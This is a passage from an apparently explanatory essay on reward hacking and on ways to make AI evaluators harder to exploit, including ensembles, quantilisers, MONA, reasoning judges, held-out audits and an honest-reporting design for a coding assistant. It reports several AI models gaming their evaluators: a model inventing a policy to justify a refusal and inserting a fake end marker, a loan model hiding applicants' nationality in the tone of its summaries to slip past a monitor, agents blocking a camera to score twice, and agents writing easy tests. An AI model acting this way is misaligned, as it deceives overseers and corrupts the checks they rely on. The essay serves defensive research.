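| Filter | Those on the proposals it receives | Have people rank a sample of those proposals |
| Training signal | Those on anything the model writes during training | Label new outputs as training goes on |
| Aim of the agent | Those on every plan the agent could find, for as long as it runs | Attack the evaluator with something at least as capable as the agent |

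Accuracy on a fixed set of old labels doesn't measure how the evaluator performs in any of these cases. Liu and colleagues make the same point in their survey of training from human feedback, where they say that reward models have to stay reliable on the outputs that optimisation will lead to.

The table assumes that nothing is trying to get past the filter or the training signal. If the model reasons about its grader, as o3 did, it may find errors that random sampling would miss. So designers who don't know their model's motive can't be sure that checking sampled outputs is enough.

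### Several evaluators instead of one

A common remedy is to average the scores of several evaluators, called an *ensemble*. If they make different mistakes, then when one overrates an answer, the others usually won't. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the evaluators are right on average, a model optimised for their mean score approaches the best achievable true reward as the number of evaluators $n$ grows, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the evaluators share.

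Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared mistakes matter. If $J$ evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators. In their tests, four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a thousand evaluators would be worth less than 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like mistakes shared by all four.

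Searching over more candidates can easily cancel the benefit of using an ensemble of evaluators. When errors have thin tails, the score of the best-scoring of $K$ candidates provably overstates its quality by at most about $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ measures the size of the ensemble's error. Going from 2 candidates to 32 multiplies this bound by 2.2, while replacing one evaluator with four that are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones divides it by only 1.2.

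A *pessimistic* score lowers a plan's rating when the evaluators disagree, or uses the lowest of their ratings. This helps only with mistakes that some evaluators don't make. If every evaluator rates a plan 8, the plan may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 with every evaluator wrong by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the scores alone can tell them apart. The cautious ensemble in the robot tests probably hit this limit on the drawer task with human labels.

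Afrin and Shihab also tried ensembles on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one was correct for about 37% of the problems. The average of five evaluators selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single evaluator. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave 10.8%, but all these differences could be due to chance. The five evaluators together more clearly outperformed the average single evaluator, by about 3 percentage points, but used five times as much computation for judging.

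A filter can also lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, even when the evaluators agree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a technique in which one network learns to predict another's output on familiar data, so a large prediction error suggests that an answer is unfamiliar. Its proofs show that lowering scores in this way can improve on ordinary best-of-$n$ selection, but they cover a simplified setting that isn't meant to be a realistic model of language.

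### Searching less

Engineers can also limit the search by generating fewer answers for the evaluator to choose from. If a model writes a particular bad answer with probability $p$, best-of-$n$ selection picks it with probability at most $np$, because it must first appear among the $n$ answers. Choosing from four answers therefore makes any particular failure at most four times as common. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the amount of search as something to hedge when the reward model is imperfect.

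Jessica Taylor's *quantilisers* apply this kind of limit to agents in general. A quantiliser, as described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution, so expected hidden damage also grows by at most a factor of $1/q$.

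Suppose a person is equally likely to carry out any of 1,000 plans. The evaluator's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, but the top-scoring plan would do 1,000 points of damage that the evaluator misses.

| Rule | Average score | Average hidden damage | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the person | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Random plan from the top half | 7.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 9.5 | 10 | −0.5 |
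| Random plan from the top 1% | 9.95 | 100 | −90 |
| Top-scoring plan | 10 | 1,000 | −990 |

Some selection gives better results than copying the person, but too much gives worse results. The best fraction here is about 45%. If the damage were 100 points instead of 1,000, it would be about 14%. A designer who doesn't know the damage can't work out the best fraction, but the guarantee still limits the loss if copying the person is known to be fairly safe.

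Choosing the base distribution is therefore the hard part. Turner and Baker doubted that any suitable one exists for random sequences of actions, since hardly any such sequence makes diamonds. The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many choices. If it picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Taylor had already found that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

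*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much the score can underrate an action. Without that limit, the rare actions that a quantiliser drops might be so valuable that copying the person would have been better.

Carey then tested quantilisers in three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, so a fully optimised robot leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers, which imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations, beat full optimisation in all three games. But in the hopping game, only the strictest quantiliser, which used the top 1% of demonstrations, did much better than a robot that imitated all of them. In the other two games, quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, even in pinball, the only game where the theory offered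 a guarantee. A trained network only approximates a quantiliser, and the approximation may have hurt performance more than the selection helped.

### Approving one step at a time

Some exploits need preparation. A coding agent that writes its own tests can write easy ones and then pass them with poor code. An evaluator that judges each step separately may find both acceptable, but ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the combination.

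Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that reward. (The senior author is Rohin Shah, Turner's critic in the exchanges about value-child.) The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In each situation $s$, training strengthens the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. This comes close to Christiano's idea of an agent that takes the actions Hugh would approve of.

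Suppose an agent writes tests, then writes code that is scored on them. Valid tests earn 1 point whether they are easy or thorough, but the code then earns 1 point on easy tests and only 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so easy tests earn 2 points in total and thorough ones 1.6. MONA scores the test-writing step separately and gives both kinds 1 point, so training doesn't push the agent towards easy tests.

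Farquhar and colleagues ran this test with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both agents had the same evaluator, which never learned to recognise the exploit. The MONA agent got a lower reward than the agent with ordinary training, but its code still did better on a separate set of good tests.

In another test, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. By design, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's tight finances as a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and said that an otherwise identical English applicant's "extremely low margin needs careful consideration". With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions.

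MONA doesn't stop an exploit that takes only one step. The coding agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and it has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. The overseer's approval also has to be a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on the outcome after a fixed copy of the model continued the task, the loan model learned to pass the applicant's nationality to that copy.

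MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that human experts first took for a mistake. Because of this drawback, they don't recommend the method for current systems.

An overseer that has to learn what to approve may cost more. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the third of MONA's original tests, a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. Heath compared the original researchers' results with those of an agent that had a learned overseer:

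| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer mostly failed to do anything useful. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might improve it or bring the exploit back. The overseer had also learned from examples of the exploit, whereas part of MONA's appeal is that it is meant to work when nobody can recognise an exploit.

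### Checklists and judges that reason

A written rubric can make an evaluator more consistent and improve its results on ordinary accuracy checks, but models trained against the evaluator may still exploit it. In the judge-training experiments of Liu and colleagues, rubrics written by the gold judge raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 42 to 61 on a scale where 100 is perfect. For a judge already trained on the gold judge's scores, agreement rose from 88 to 90. Models trained against the judge with rubrics still exploited it, and their gold scores fell.

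An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring had almost the same agreement, 89, but models trained against it earned rising scores from the gold judge. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens before each score were easier to exploit than those that wrote about 200, and the best results came with nearly 1,000. When a reasoning judge hadn't been trained on examples of the gold judge's reasoning, models exploited it much as they exploited judges that didn't reason.

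At least part of the rise in gold scores came from a trick that one of these models had learned. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits, it refused, inserted a marker suggesting its response had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and cited an invented policy banning such essays.

Reasoning judges also take a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used as many graphics processors to run the judge as to train the model. Training took about six times as long when the judge compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them separately.

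Rubrics and reasoning therefore do more to help a judge apply its criteria than to help it resist attack. A rubric can help more if each item refers to evidence that the model being judged can't write itself, such as the result of a test run. In these experiments, the judge saw little except the user's request and the model's own text, some of which assessed the quality of the rest.

### Keeping the evaluator up to date

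An evaluator trained on a model's early outputs becomes less accurate as training changes what the model writes. The direct solution is to collect human labels on the new outputs. This was the most useful step in the robot tests, but it is slow and expensive.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old labels instead. From time to time, they retrain the reward model and give more weight to comparisons between answers that the current model is likely to write. In principle, the weight for a comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$ is

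$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{now}}$ and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ are the probabilities that the current and starting models give each answer.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to summarise forum posts, using a larger reward model in place of people. The larger model rated the trained model's summaries higher than reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training, and 73.6% of the time after training with two corrections to the reward model.

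Much of this gain may have come from another change. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model, they also reset the drift penalty to measure from the current model. In a separate single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep training stable, they also had to shrink the differences between the comparisons' weights so much that a comparison a million times more likely under the current model counted only about 1.4% more.

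Reweighting the old comparisons can't add information they don't contain. If no annotator ever saw an invented policy, no choice of weights will teach the reward model to reject one. New labels can, but only if the annotators recognise that the policy is invented.

### An evaluator that training never uses

A model can't learn the particular weaknesses of an evaluator that has no influence on its training. In the MONA coding test, only the separate tests showed that the agent with the higher reward wrote worse code. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, puts the risk of the main system exploiting a helper model at high when the helper provides rewards and at low to medium when the helper only audits. These ratings are the group's own judgement.

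An audit that is meant to be separate from training can easily come under optimisation pressure. FAR.AI points out that this happens when engineers use the audit to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. Suppose a bad model has a 10% chance of passing an audit by luck. If engineers train five bad models and release any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%.

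The audit should also use a different method from the training evaluator, since the small model that fooled the gold judge also fooled GPT-4.1. Using two separate language models as auditors may not help much either. Afrin and Shihab found that answer rankings by two held-out judges from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to disagree about which answers were better. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different kinds of check, such as an exact test and a learned judge.

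Good audits need a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a formal limit on how far search could mislead an ensemble, but with 80 pairs of checked answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

### Whether better evaluators are the answer

Turner and Baker thought several of these measures did not solve the basic problem. If an agent wants a high score, a smarter evaluator or an extra check for suspicious plans becomes one more thing for it to get past.

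There is some evidence that a more capable evaluator isn't necessarily more secure. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent for the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. Go has exact rules, and KataGo had trained specifically to beat opponents, so this result is discouraging for evaluators that judge vaguer things.

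Defenders of debate and amplification think stronger evaluators are needed anyway. In *debate*, AI systems argue for opposing answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments while a person judges. In *amplification*, a person judges with help from AI assistants that each work on part of the question. Shah told Turner he would study both even if he were sure AI should have goals of its own. Better oversight could help trainers avoid rewarding the wrong thing and notice when an agent has learned something slightly different from what they wanted.

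Turner agreed that such methods would probably produce agents with their own goals rather than grader-optimisers. But he expected researchers to waste time trying to make graders impossible to exploit when they could be studying how rewards change a network.

Later experiments give each of them some support. Azarbal and colleagues trained a model with flawless labels and it still learned to cheat, so judging outcomes better isn't enough if nobody knows what else the training reinforces. But Kutasov and colleagues, who wanted to instil values, got worse results when a poorly suited evaluator selected their training examples. Shah allowed that an evaluator might not need to be as robust to instil a value as to withstand a grader-optimiser. Nobody knows how much less robust it can be, and it has to be more robust if the model starts aiming at the score before training ends.

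### A coding assistant that reports honestly

Suppose a company wants an assistant that works on a program for several hours and then reports truthfully on what it did. The intended value is that a developer who reads the report ends up with correct beliefs about the work.

Asking a judge "Is this report honest?" would repeat the mistake of trusting the model's own account. The company can instead require answers to fixed questions and score each answer against evidence that the assistant can't edit:

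| Question to the assistant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Do all the original tests pass? | A new run of the original tests on a clean copy |
| Which tests did you change or disable? | A comparison of the test files before and after |
| Does any code return a fixed answer to pass a test? | New tests with different inputs, then a reading of the code |
| Which requests did you not carry out? | A reasoning judge that compares the requests with the changes |
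| What did you leave unchecked? | A record of commands, stored where the assistant can't write |

A program decides everything it can. The judge sees the request, the assistant's answers to the questions and the evidence, but not the assistant's remarks about the quality of its work. It can answer "can't tell", and people review a sample of those cases. False answers and false confessions lose points. True answers, including admissions of failure, don't change the score, so the assistant can't gain by padding the report. The score doesn't use the assistant's private reasoning, because penalising what it writes there may only teach it to write less.

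The score for the programming itself should come from hidden tests and never from the report. A false claim of success then gains nothing. For work without such tests, suppose a false claim gains $g$ points when nobody notices, costs $L$ points when someone does, and the chance of detection is $d$. Lying loses points on average only if

$$dL > (1-d)\,g$$

If the checks catch one lie in four, the penalty must be more than three times the gain. Even then, the penalty gives a score-seeking assistant a reason to be honest only where it expects checks.

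The assistant should do only light search. It may write up to four versions of the code, and the company uses the hidden tests to select one, but the assistant writes only one report, on the selected version. In training, the company scores test-writing separately from the code that later has to pass those tests, as in MONA. People also check 300 new reports at regular intervals. If they find no lies that the evaluator missed, they can be 95% confident that such lies occur in fewer than about 1% of reports. If they find any, they add them to the evaluator's training data and pause the assistant's training until the evaluator catches them. Inoculation prompting might limit the wider harm from undetected exploits.

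The company keeps two checks out of training. In one, a separate team writes tasks that look ordinary but are impossible to finish, so any claim of success is false. Developers read the whole report on each task, including the free text, and say whether they think the work is complete. This measures the beliefs the company cares about, and it can catch a misleading summary even when every scored answer in the report is true.

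The other check uses Højmark and colleagues' method of opposing beliefs. One copy of the assistant learns that graders reward honest reports, and another learns that they reward claims of success. If only the second copy lies, the assistant has learned to satisfy its evaluator.

If the assistant fails either check, the engineers need to change the training and write new impossible tasks before they test it again. Otherwise they will gradually select an assistant that is good at passing those particular tasks.
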